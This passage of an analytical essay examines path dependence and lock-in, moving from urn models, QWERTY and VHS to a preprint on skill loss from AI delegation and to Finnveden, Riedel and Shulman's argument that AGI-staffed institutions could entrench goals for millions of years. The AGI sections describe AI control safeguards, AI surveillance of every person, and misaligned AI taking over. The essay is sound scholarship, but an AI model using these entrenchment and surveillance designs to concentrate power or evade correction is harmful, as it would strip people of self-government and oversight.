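The more serious difficulty is that the possible outcomes depend on facts about the feedback that are hard to establish. Suppose the chance of adding a ball of a given colour is proportional to that colour's count raised to some power *β*. If *β* is below 1, both colours tend towards half the balls, whatever happened early on. If *β* is exactly 1, the share can settle anywhere. If *β* is above 1, one colour takes over. To know whether mixed outcomes remain possible, an analyst therefore has to know whether the real *β* is below, at or above 1. Gottfried and Grosskinsky admit that feedback functions can "barely be measured in real systems". Powers of 0.99 and 1.01 would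 look almost identical for a very long time before leading to opposite outcomes.

The timing of the threshold also matters. Under a rule like the squared one, the chance that the smaller colour eventually wins shrinks exponentially with the number of balls already in the urn, for a given starting share. A small lead could be decisive if half the world's governments have already chosen a form when the feedback strengthens, but the outcome would be hard to predict if only three have.

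### Arthur's competing technologies

A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable to adopt as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled competition between two such technologies, A and B. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each knows what the technologies are worth at that moment and picks the one worth more to them.

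Suppose fans of technology A get 10 from A and 7.5 from B at the start, fans of technology B get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone picks their favourite. Once either technology is three adopters ahead, even the other's fans do better with it, so everyone picks it from then on. Until then, A's lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses, and it takes nine adoptions on average for one technology to get three ahead.

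With diminishing returns, by contrast, a technology that gets ahead in the model becomes less attractive, for instance because its inputs get more expensive. People then switch to the other technology, and the shares tend towards half each. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites.

The random order of arrival in Arthur's model stands for what he calls "historical small events". He defines these as events outside the observer's knowledge, and adds that someone who knew everything about the world could predict them. His open outcomes are therefore *epistemically* possible, in the terms of the previous section. For all the observer knows, either technology could win, even if the order of arrival is already settled and only one of them really can.

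Arthur asked four things about each outcome:

- whether an observer can predict the market shares
- whether small events average out in the end
- whether a small tax or subsidy can still change what people choose
- whether the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody has passed over an option with a higher return

Under increasing returns, the answer to the first three questions is no, and efficiency is no longer guaranteed. Only the efficiency question involves judging outcomes as better or worse, and Arthur says it has "nothing to do with randomness". His later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), likewise says only that the economy can end up on a path that is "not necessarily efficient". So his claim that early events narrow later outcomes doesn't depend on whether the winning technology was a good one.

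Sensitivity to initial conditions is a different property, as Page points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, though many economists would say that such a process has it too. Every run of the Pólya urn starts with the same two balls, and the runs differ because of what happens afterwards.

### QWERTY and the three degrees

The most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. According to Arthur, early typewriters mostly had their keys in alphabetical order, and the typing bars kept jamming. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys, with a top row beginning QWERTY, so that the bars would come up from different directions in most words. Employers bought these machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it.

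In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David used the story of the QWERTY keyboard to introduce path dependence to economists. He called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* lists his three conditions: the parts of a system have to fit together, using a common technique brings increasing returns, and investments are hard to reverse. All three hold for a typist whose training is useful only on a machine with the right keys.

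David also claimed that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system", because August Dvorak's rival layout was much better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this claim. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence and accuse other economists of using good evidence for the weaker degrees to support the strongest. They illustrate the degrees with VHS and Beta, two incompatible video recorder formats from the 1970s.

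| Degree | What it claims | What it would mean for VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events affected the outcome. | The formats were equally good, and VHS won by chance. |
| Second | The outcome is regrettable, but nobody could have known at the time. | Beta proved better only after VHS had taken over. |
| Third | The outcome is worse, and people had a feasible way to avoid or fix it. | Most buyers preferred Beta but didn't know that others did too. |

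First-degree path dependence is descriptive, at least on Liebowitz and Margolis's formal definition, which requires only that an action at one time affects the choices available later. (They also describe it more loosely as a case where the path "happens to be optimal", which would require ranking the possible paths.) An analyst can establish that an early choice of army still restricts a government fifty years later without judging whether this was good.

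Calling an outcome regrettable, or an error that someone could have fixed, requires a standard of better and worse. Liebowitz and Margolis use wealth, measured as total net benefits discounted to the present. If they state this standard openly, others can check the comparison, as with the cost limits in the previous section. A board member who cares more about who gets the wealth could accept their calculations and still deny that anyone made a mistake. The third degree also includes purely factual claims, such as that someone had the necessary information and a feasible way to act on it.

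These factual claims are the weak part of the QWERTY story. Arthur had cited a report that Dvorak's layout was 35% faster. David repeated a claim that a typist could recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. If that were true, any large employer could have profited easily by retraining its typists, yet hardly any did. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in a 1990 paper that the QWERTY case was highly problematic. In the later work, they add that David blamed decentralised decision-making for the survival of the wrong keyboard. That implies somebody could have fixed the problem, and he would need separate evidence to show this.

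Liebowitz and Margolis also question Arthur's theory. In a numerical example from his 1989 article, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises more with each new adopter. On one reading of the numbers, B becomes better for everyone once there are more than 30 adopters. If people know this and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, choosing A is bad luck. Choosing A is an avoidable error only if the adopters know just what the next adopter will get, while someone else knows that B is better and fails to profit from it. Liebowitz and Margolis think this will be rare, because the owner of B could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later.

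The history of video recorders shows that an early lead doesn't always decide the outcome. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. The formats were technically very similar, but VHS had a bigger cassette and could record for longer. It is also hard to say that the worse format won without first deciding how much picture quality and a small cassette matter compared with recording a whole football game.

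Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets and depend on what "inferior" means, but they add that less is known outside markets. This gap matters because nobody owns elected government, so nobody can pay countries to adopt it early out of future profits. A powerful state could subsidise allies that copy its constitution, but the incentive to subsidise early adoption, which kept video buyers from being locked in to Betamax, seems much weaker for forms of government.

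The dispute over QWERTY is mostly about whether the outcome was bad and whether anyone could have fixed it. An analyst doesn't have to settle either question to say that early adoption helped make QWERTY the standard.

### A critical level of AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint, apply path dependence to a capability threshold directly. They claim that there is a critical level of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses and, for practical purposes, doesn't come back. Their model has two equations:

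dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill, D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn by doing tasks themselves and forget by delegating them, at rates set by α and β. The constant ε, normally 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they have no skill left. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ).

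Park and colleagues base the first equation on three assumptions: learning requires existing skill, learning requires practice, and people forget what they don't use. For any K below 1, the equations have two stable end states. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and in the other, they delegate everything and have no skill. Which state a society reaches depends on where it starts. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

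The preprint nevertheless puts the critical level, defined as the point where skill falls most steeply, at about 0.85. It bases this on simulations of 100 people whose skill and delegation also vary at random. Average final skill was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to the random variation, which can push people into the unskilled state early.

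The simulated people start with an average skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks, which probably affects the critical level too. In the preprint's equations, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their tasks stay near full skill for every K below 1. When the learning rate, forgetting rate and other settings were changed, the critical level stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. Still, the 0.85 figure describes a particular simulated society with a particular history, not AI in general.

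#### How irreversible is the loss?

The irreversibility depends heavily on the factor (H + ε) in the learning term. If ε is zero, a society with no skill can never learn any, even if it gets rid of AI and practises all day. This result follows only from the first assumption.

With ε = 0.01, people do recover once they stop delegating. The preprint's supplement gives about 2,000 time units for getting from zero to half of full skill, while the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8. Solving the first equation with D = 0 and the preprint's learning rate of 0.05 gives about 92. The figure of 2,000 matches the time it would take to reach full skill, not half, if learning stayed at its very slow initial rate. For comparison, the simulations run for 200 time units. These numbers don't support the preprint's claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

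Recovery would be faster still if beginners learned from books and teachers as easily as anyone else. The factor (H + ε) would then disappear from the learning term, and getting back to half of full skill would take about 14 time units. Neither version is obviously right. Someone who has never seen algebra will struggle with calculus, as Park and colleagues point out, but a society that has forgotten calculus may still have the textbooks. A craft that nobody ever wrote down would be much harder to recover.

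People still might not recover. In the model, they have no reason to stop delegating as long as a capable AI is available and everyone around them uses it, so the unskilled state remains stable. This result is about what people will choose. Claiming that removing the AI wouldn't help is much stronger and requires evidence about how societies relearn lost skills.

Park and colleagues have little evidence of that kind. They fit their forgetting rates to real findings, such as one that doctors who had used AI-assisted colonoscopy for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer precancerous growths when they went back to working without it. But a study that finds a decline doesn't show that ability drops abruptly past a critical level, or that the loss can't be reversed. They acknowledge this and call the critical level a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

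#### One day a week without AI

The preprint also tests a policy of making people do some tasks without AI. The simulated people start with an average skill of about 0.8. At K = 0.9, this falls to 0.159 without the policy and to 0.305 if people do 20% of tasks themselves. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability than having no policy, but people still lose more than half of their initial skill. Keeping average skill above 0.5 requires them to do 40% of tasks themselves.

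Someone who would be happy never to do arithmetic by hand again could run the same simulation and get the same numbers. But Park and colleagues also say that one AI-free workday a week has a "favorable cost-benefit ratio", because it reduces productivity by only about 20% on those days. To make that claim, they have to decide how much human skill is worth compared with output, which the two equations don't determine.

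## Lock-in after AGI, argued as feasible rather than good

The analyst still has to explain how her world government could last a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give probably the most detailed explanation so far in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any of a wide range of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone will or should build one.

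Finnveden and colleagues think that the far future is open now but could become settled fairly soon. Many people would deny that it can depend on early events. They might expect humanity to die out within a million years, evolution to favour whoever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection to bring everyone to the same goal, in which case the outcome is more or less settled already. Others expect the choices of intelligent beings to stay unpredictable forever.

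The argument has three premises, all of which assume AGI. People can store a detailed set of goals without losing any of it. They can build institutions out of AI systems that stay faithful to those goals. Such an institution can defend itself if most of the world's powers agree to set it up and give it the means. None of this requires AI much cleverer than people. Lock-in might not be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, though, because developers may need more time to make the systems stable enough.

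### Storing a goal

Writing preserves some of what earlier people wanted, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind as well as a text. The mind could be a copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent a long time with the founders learning how they would handle unusual cases. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

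The stored data then has to stay exact. A reader asked how much extra storage this would take, and Finnveden and colleagues worked out an example in the comments on the paper. Ordinary computer memory flips a given bit with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a day, so a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of getting through a billion years without a flip. Suppose the computer keeps three copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day. An error now takes two flips on the same day, but a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would still pick up about two million errors. With five copies, an error takes three flips on the same day. For each bit, the daily chance of that is

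10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

and the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without a single error. Keeping the data at five sites, in case of earthquakes and clumsy technicians, brings the total to 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for everything a civilisation knows, but it's cheap for a few crucial minds.

The weak point is that the calculation treats errors as independent. Random bit flips mostly are, but a faulty software update could corrupt every copy at once. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence fails for large events, and they rely on distance between sites and on the institution's defences to deal with those. They call this part of the argument solid, which seems fair as long as the claim is only about storage, since preserving a constitution perfectly does not ensure that officials will follow it.

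### Keeping an institution faithful

A government staffed by AI wouldn't depend on officials with aims of their own if its founders solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had solved it. They think the founders of a dominant institution would face an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough and wouldn't have to share the founders' goals perfectly. The founders could also ban rival AI, so theirs could be slow and expensive without being outcompeted.

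An AI that starts out faithful might still change as it learns. Humans seem to store their values in habits and intuitions, which new experiences sometimes shift. If AGI turns out to be similar, the institution would need safeguards. It could restart its systems regularly from an old, well-tested version. Copies that have learned little could supervise copies that have learned a lot, and veto anything alarming. For a major decision, the institution could run many copies of the original, brief each one differently, and have them debate before voting. It could also test its systems in fake crises and inspect their internal workings. As a last resort, it could ban whole subjects, including philosophy, that unsettle its systems.

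One reader of the paper raised a good objection to this. In a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, an AI might find an argument for a design that supposedly yields twice as much pleasure from the same resources. If the argument is wrong but all the civilisation's AIs share the reasoning flaw that makes it convincing, copies that check other copies will approve it. Finnveden and colleagues replied that a civilisation could avoid this by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs confined to narrow jobs and none doing anything that looked like ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea. The reader also doubted that technology could advance without philosophy, since people have to work out how to use each new invention safely.

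The reply supports the premise, but only for a narrower range of futures. A world can probably keep its goals for a very long time if it stops pursuing philosophy, but it is much less clear that it can do so if it continues. Finnveden and colleagues admit that institutions which pursue philosophy might all end up behaving alike, in which case different starting goals wouldn't lead to many different futures. They rate this premise as less certain than the other two. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't exclude every source of drift. They estimate that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, for practical purposes.

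Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world if nobody solves alignment. The analyst therefore can't simply go back to a list of governments like today's, and none of her four entries describes this outcome.

Some of the safeguards involve resetting AI systems' minds and putting them through staged emergencies, which would be monstrous if the systems could suffer. Finnveden and colleagues say so but still analyze them, because they also want to know what unscrupulous people could do. The analyst had the same reason to keep mass killing on her list.

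### Resisting disruption

The remaining premise is about an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to keep it. Natural disasters are the smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Machines should survive such disasters better than people, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their damage by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power. Complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, so an institution would probably have to spread into space to last much longer.

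Rebels are a bigger threat. In principle, the institution could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. By the paper's figures, renting the computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world economic output. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to become affordable, because the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade and AGI should make the world much richer. Ten years of falling prices would cut the annual bill to about $117 trillion at the slowest rate, which is still too much, and to about $2.3 trillion at the fastest.

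The institution probably wouldn't need total surveillance. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to found a competitor in space. It might also have to suppress a few ideas, if its own AI systems were vulnerable to them.

Finnveden and colleagues call this part of the argument solid too. Their main uncertainty about military threats is cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than the institution when they first encounter it.

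The assumption of dominance seems less reliable than any of the defences. It requires a "large majority" of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution. This identifies who would have to act, and the institution could outlast its founders, but no single state can make the others agree. Finnveden and colleagues conceded in the comments that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. They still saw a non-trivial chance that the powers would agree on a compromise institution, or that each would become stable behind strong defences.

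### A 20% chance of being feasible

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, since it could survive by giving up growth and new technology. Lasting a trillion years is harder because the civilisation would need space travel and might meet aliens. The universe is also only about 13 billion years old, so nobody can be sure what will happen physically over that long a period. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a credence of at least 20% that this is feasible.

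The 20% is the probability that someone *could* build such a society, not that anyone will. If there were a one in ten chance of anyone building it given that it's feasible, the probability of a trillion-year society would be only 2%.

The analyst can now meet Katzav's demand for a mechanism. But her scenario of a government that lasts a million years is probably still only "possibly possible" by Betz's stricter standard, because nobody has shown how to keep an AI faithful for even a century.

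### Keeping likelihood and desirability apart

Finnveden and colleagues give examples of goals that people could store, such as keeping decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, maintaining reverence for a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. The same error correction and supervision would work for all of these, so a reader who approves of only one can still check the argument for the rest. The exceptions are goals that locking in would itself violate, such as a commitment never to lock anything in.

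The paper discusses whether stable institutions would be good in only three short paragraphs, which say that bad values could become permanent but that permanent human rights might be welcome. It discusses likelihood at greater length. One argument is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability is 63% within 10,000 years and more than 99.99% within 100,000. This is the earlier calculation about collapse, applied to reaching stability instead, and it depends on the same doubtful assumption that the yearly chance stays constant.

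Finnveden and colleagues also argue that some people would want lock-in, which is still a descriptive claim. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and had some of the other gods' names erased. The old religion gradually came back after his death, but he might have prevented that if he had had the means. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individuals.

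The authors are open about their values. They chose the topic partly because a badly designed stable institution could be a catastrophe, and partly because liberal democracy might need some stability to survive. Weber would have seen nothing wrong with this, since these values influenced which question they asked but not how many copies of a bit are needed to prevent an error.

The reader who described the shared flaw in reasoning also questioned, in a comment on Finnveden and colleagues, whether "technologically feasible" is worth knowing. If the only way to lock something in loses 99% of the potential value of the universe, the reader wrote, that loss matters more than the feasibility. The reader then wondered whether this was unfair, since other people might not find the feasibility obvious. The complaint is reasonable, but a loss of "value", like "unacceptable hardship", needs to be restated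 as something that can be checked. One version might be "a civilisation that stops all research will never reach 99% of the stars it could have settled".

### Whether someone could change course, or will

Forecasters use "lock-in" in several senses. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if "there is notable uncertainty about how that feature will turn out" over the long term before that time, and "the uncertainty has been significantly reduced" afterwards. By this reduction they mean "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". Human extinction would count, as would settlers leaving for space in different directions, if this made it impossible for them ever to coordinate again.

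Uncertainty here means the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as random. If it meant ordinary people's uncertainty, a discovery could count as locking in the future merely by revealing something that was already settled.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term differently. Finnveden and colleagues quote his definition, in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) also describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Here "bad" describes the futures, so something good could presumably be locked in too.

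Suppose an ageless ruler commands the only army on Earth, made up entirely of machines. She could restore elections with one order but never will, and anyone who knew her well enough could predict this with near certainty. The form of government is locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but apparently not under Ord's, because she could easily change it.

Ord's definition might still cover the case if the ruler's character makes her *unable* to give the order. But then somebody has to decide when a firm intention becomes an inability. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition for roughly this reason. It requires a list of which entities count and what options each has. The list is especially hard to draw up for AI systems designed to reject certain changes, because such a system might hold every code it needs to hand over power and still be certain never to use them.

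A definition based on probability handles the ruler better, but it leaves out who could still change the outcome, which the board would want to know. If only she can restore elections, a campaign to restore them would have to persuade her rather than the public. Finnveden and colleagues also admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current opinions from a thoughtful society that is willing to reconsider but very unlikely to. The analyst can report this difference without taking sides by describing how new evidence and arguments would affect each.

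Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in most important century*, uses "lock-in" in a simpler sense: things like who holds power stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. This covers the immortal ruler but not a world that has become certain to alternate between two ruling parties forever, while Finnveden and colleagues' definition can cover both.

Nick Bostrom's "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" shows how far apart ability and probability can be. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, accepts that it could be good, bad or neutral. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from his later book, a set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means only that it is patient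 and alert to existential risks, so a wise singleton could be a cruel one. (If "existential risks" includes every loss of humanity's potential, a value judgement comes back in, but "risks of dying out" would do here.)

Human intelligence appears to pass the threshold already. Yet no singleton exists, and the far future is still wide open by Finnveden and colleagues' measure. Passing the threshold changes what someone could do under ideal conditions, but it doesn't make any particular outcome likely.

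### Whether the value words can come out

Finnveden and colleagues say they will mostly apply their definition to "(at least somewhat) important features" of the long-term future. Without that restriction, the definition covers almost anything. Before July 1969, nobody could be sure who would walk on the Moon first. Afterwards the answer was settled for good, so Neil Armstrong's first step would be a lock-in event.

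Formation Research had the same difficulty when it tried to define lock-in neutrally in *What is lock-in*. It counted a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within some margin of error, for a long time. That definition includes the Great Wall of China and the pyramids, so the group had to add a list of features "we care about", such as decision-making structures, ideologies, and scientific and technological progress. Setting the margin of error also takes some judgement, because someone has to decide how many bricks can move before the Great Wall counts as a different wall.

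The analyst can drop the word "important" if she names the feature. For example, she might say that whether people can vote out their rulers was uncertain before AGI and almost certain thirty years later. Anyone can check that, including people who think voting is unimportant. She had already judged voting important when she chose to write about it, but that was only the weak kind of deciding. The general claim that "AGI will bring lock-in" still needs the word "important", because some feature of the world is always becoming settled.

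Finnveden and colleagues define *global value lock-in* as a time after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This part of the definition is descriptive, since it concerns which values people hold. But they count a temporary lock-in only if it lasts at least millions of years and "substantially affects how valuable humanity's long-run future is", and applying that last condition requires a judgment about what makes a future valuable.

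Suppose every powerful actor worships the sun for ten million years, until aliens stop them, but otherwise rules much as anyone else would have. A devout Catholic might see the worship as an immense loss, while an atheist might see it as harmless. They would agree on what happened but not on whether it was a lock-in. To settle that, they would have to agree on how much two futures differ in value, which they don't need to do to choose which features of those futures to describe.

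This clause is easy to remove. Finnveden and colleagues could have required only that a lock-in last at least a million years. The definition would then include the sun worshippers and some other cases that many readers find trivial, but the argument about storage, faithfulness and defence would not change.

### MacAskill's persistent path-dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill deliberately includes value in the concept. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he calls Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he thinks the word is awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, when some of the central cases involve rulers who could change their minds but won't. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which he defines as an effect that could easily not have happened, that will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's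 lifetime, and that predictably changes the expected value of the future, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

Because of the last condition, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an outcome counts as persistent path-dependence. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence. Suppose two analysts agree that this could go either way and that the effects would be permanent. If one thinks a Chinese-led future would be just as good as an American-led one, and the other thinks it would be much worse, only the second can call the outcome persistent path-dependence.

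MacAskill needs the condition because he is answering a practical objection. Some people who care about the far future think the effects of anything we do now will "wash out" over time, unless it causes or prevents extinction. If they're right, it's worth trying to prevent extinction but not to improve the civilisation that survives.

He first replies that extinction isn't such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. That leaves at most about a 25% chance that this part of the universe stays empty. So anyone who wants to save humanity for the sake of the far future is mostly comparing one civilisation with another, which, according to the objection, nobody can usefully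 do.

MacAskill then lists ways in which early events could have lasting effects. Each would remove something that has kept history moving.

| Mechanism | What it would remove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-run institutions | Successors who reinterpret the rules | An AI enforces a constitution, checked against its own original copy |
| Immortality | The death of rulers | Stalin staffs the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself |
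| Designed beings | New generations with new values | A dictator's subjects support him because somebody designed them to |
| Self-modification | People changing their minds | A zealot makes himself permanently certain of his religion |
| Technological maturity | Disruptive inventions | Nobody can invent anything that would upset the existing order |
| Concentrated power | Competition | A dictator never has to listen to opposing views |
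| Defence-dominance | Conquest | Whoever reaches a star system first keeps it |

Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented all major technologies. Finnveden and colleagues note that, for their purposes, only technologies that could cause large shifts in power have to count as major, which keeps the term descriptive.

#### Whether effects wash out

The wash-out objection draws on the fact that very little in history has lasted. MacAskill replies that past change is a poor guide, because a roulette ball also moves wildly until it drops into a slot. The comparison doesn't show that history will settle in the same way. The table answers the objection better, because anyone who thinks effects will still wash out after AGI has to say what will keep changing things once death, invention and conquest are gone. MacAskill also drew on history in his 2022 book *What We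 Owe the Future*, which described a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls that pattern contentious, but the 2025 argument depends on it much less.

Rulers wouldn't need every mechanism at once. Suppose a world government can make itself very likely to survive for ten years, and uses that time to make itself very likely to survive for another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling and "very likely" means 95%, the government needs 17 periods to reach a million years, and its chance of doing so is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. If every period lasted ten years, it would need 100,000 of them and would have practically no chance. If the periods doubled and the risk of failure halved each time, starting from 5%, the government would have about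 a 90% chance of lasting forever.

These figures are only illustrative, and the argument depends on whether a government could keep doubling its expected lifespan. Many past rulers wanted to and couldn't. MacAskill thinks the process may already be possible. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have started it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the founders' ideas.

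Readers raised several doubts in 2025 in comments on MacAskill's own summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...*. One argued that self-modification and designed beings would speed up evolution, so anyone who locked in their values would lose to those who could still change. Another thought that people crave novelty too much to fix their beliefs for ever, and that civilisations in different star systems would diverge because messages between them take years.

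The point about evolution is the most damaging, because it shows that the mechanisms depend on one another. A zealot who can never change his mind is a stable ruler only if he has no competitors, so self-modification produces lock-in only when combined with concentrated power or strong defences. The craving for novelty matters less, since a few powerful people without it would be enough for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues argue that distance need not prevent lock-in, because settlers out of contact with one another could still keep identical goals and carry rules for settling any differences when they meet. That works only if the settlers' AI systems don't drift, which is the least certain of the argument's three premises.

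#### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. The estimate is his own view, not the result of a calculation. He expects much of the change to come quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

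It is also a different kind of number from the 20% that Finnveden and colleagues give. Suppose the value of the future depends on only two things, whether elections survive and whether states have official religions. Each is a fifty-fifty chance and independent of the other. If elections make a difference of *a* to the value and religion a difference of *b*, the variance is (*a*² + *b*²)/4. Now suppose this century settles the question of elections and leaves religion open. The share of the variance that disappears is

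*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

The figure is 90% for someone who thinks elections matter three times as much as religion, and 10% for someone who thinks the reverse. Both are right, even though they have the same evidence and the same probabilities.

But a would-be autocrat who hates elections as much as the first person loves them also gets 90%, because squaring removes the minus sign. To estimate the variance, people have to say how much each feature matters, but not which outcome is better. This requires more than the weak kind of deciding but less than a ranking. MacAskill also needs a ranking, because he wants to know which outcomes to promote.

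## Counting the futures that remain

Before anyone can count the futures that remain, someone has to decide which differences make two futures distinct. The count therefore depends on a judgment, even though it puts no value on any future and so looks more modest than MacAskill's estimate of variance. The critic on the foundation's board could fairly ask who made that judgment.

### Eight futures

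If only three things about the future can vary, namely whether the world has one government or many, whether people's welfare is high or low, and whether people can revise their institutions, then there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 detailed futures. Suppose AGI lets the first country that builds it absorb all the others, and no country can ever break away. The four futures with many governments are then no longer possible. The four with a single government remain, because welfare under the new world state could still be high or low, and people could still be able or unable to revise its institutions.

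A nationalist on the board cares only whether his country will govern itself. He sorts the eight futures into two kinds and sees one of them disappear, so he thinks the threshold has settled everything. A doctor on the board doesn't mind who governs, but cares how well people live and whether they can fix their mistakes. She sorts the same futures into four kinds, all of which survive, so she thinks the threshold has settled nothing. Neither is mistaken, because they sorted the futures by different criteria.

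Each of them is using a partition, a way of sorting detailed futures into kinds so that futures of one kind count as the same. The loss in bits is

log₂(kinds before ÷ kinds after)

so halving the number of kinds costs one bit. The table adds three more readers.

| Reader | What makes two futures different | Kinds before | Kinds after | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | One government or many | 2 | 1 | 1 |
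| Doctor | Welfare and revisability | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Archivist | Every detail | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Historian of diplomacy | Every detail, but all world states are alike | 5 | 1 | 2.32 |
| World-state lawyer | Every detail, but all futures with many governments are alike | 5 | 4 | 0.32 |

The loss from the same event ranges from zero to 2.32 bits depending on the reader, although these readers have decided only in the weak sense. A cosmopolitan who wants a world state would report the same loss as the nationalist but would welcome it.

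Some claims hold however anyone sorts the futures into kinds. Removing futures can never increase the number of kinds, and if one threshold removes everything that another removes and more, it can't leave more kinds than the other does. But many comparisons depend on the sorting. Crossing a different threshold might abolish poverty and leave politics unchanged. That would remove the four futures with low welfare and leave four detailed futures, as the conquest does. The nationalist would say that the conquest closes off more, and someone who cares only about welfare would say that abolishing poverty does.

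The count treats a very unlikely kind of future as equal to a likely one. Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, corrects for this by taking into account the probability *p* of each kind. If a single world government was already 90% likely before the threshold, the nationalist's uncertainty was only about 0.47 bits. But he still had to choose the kinds before he could give them probabilities.

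### Listing everything instead

The analyst might try to avoid the choice by describing the four surviving futures to the board in full detail and letting each member sort them. This works when there are only eight futures to start with. The nationalist and the doctor can both get their answers from the same short list, and the analyst doesn't have to know what either of them cares about.

It stops working as soon as she describes a real society. Thirty yes/no features already make about a billion detailed futures. Three hundred make about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and would still describe a country like Belgium only thinly. She has to leave out nearly everything, and readers can't sort the futures by features she has left out.

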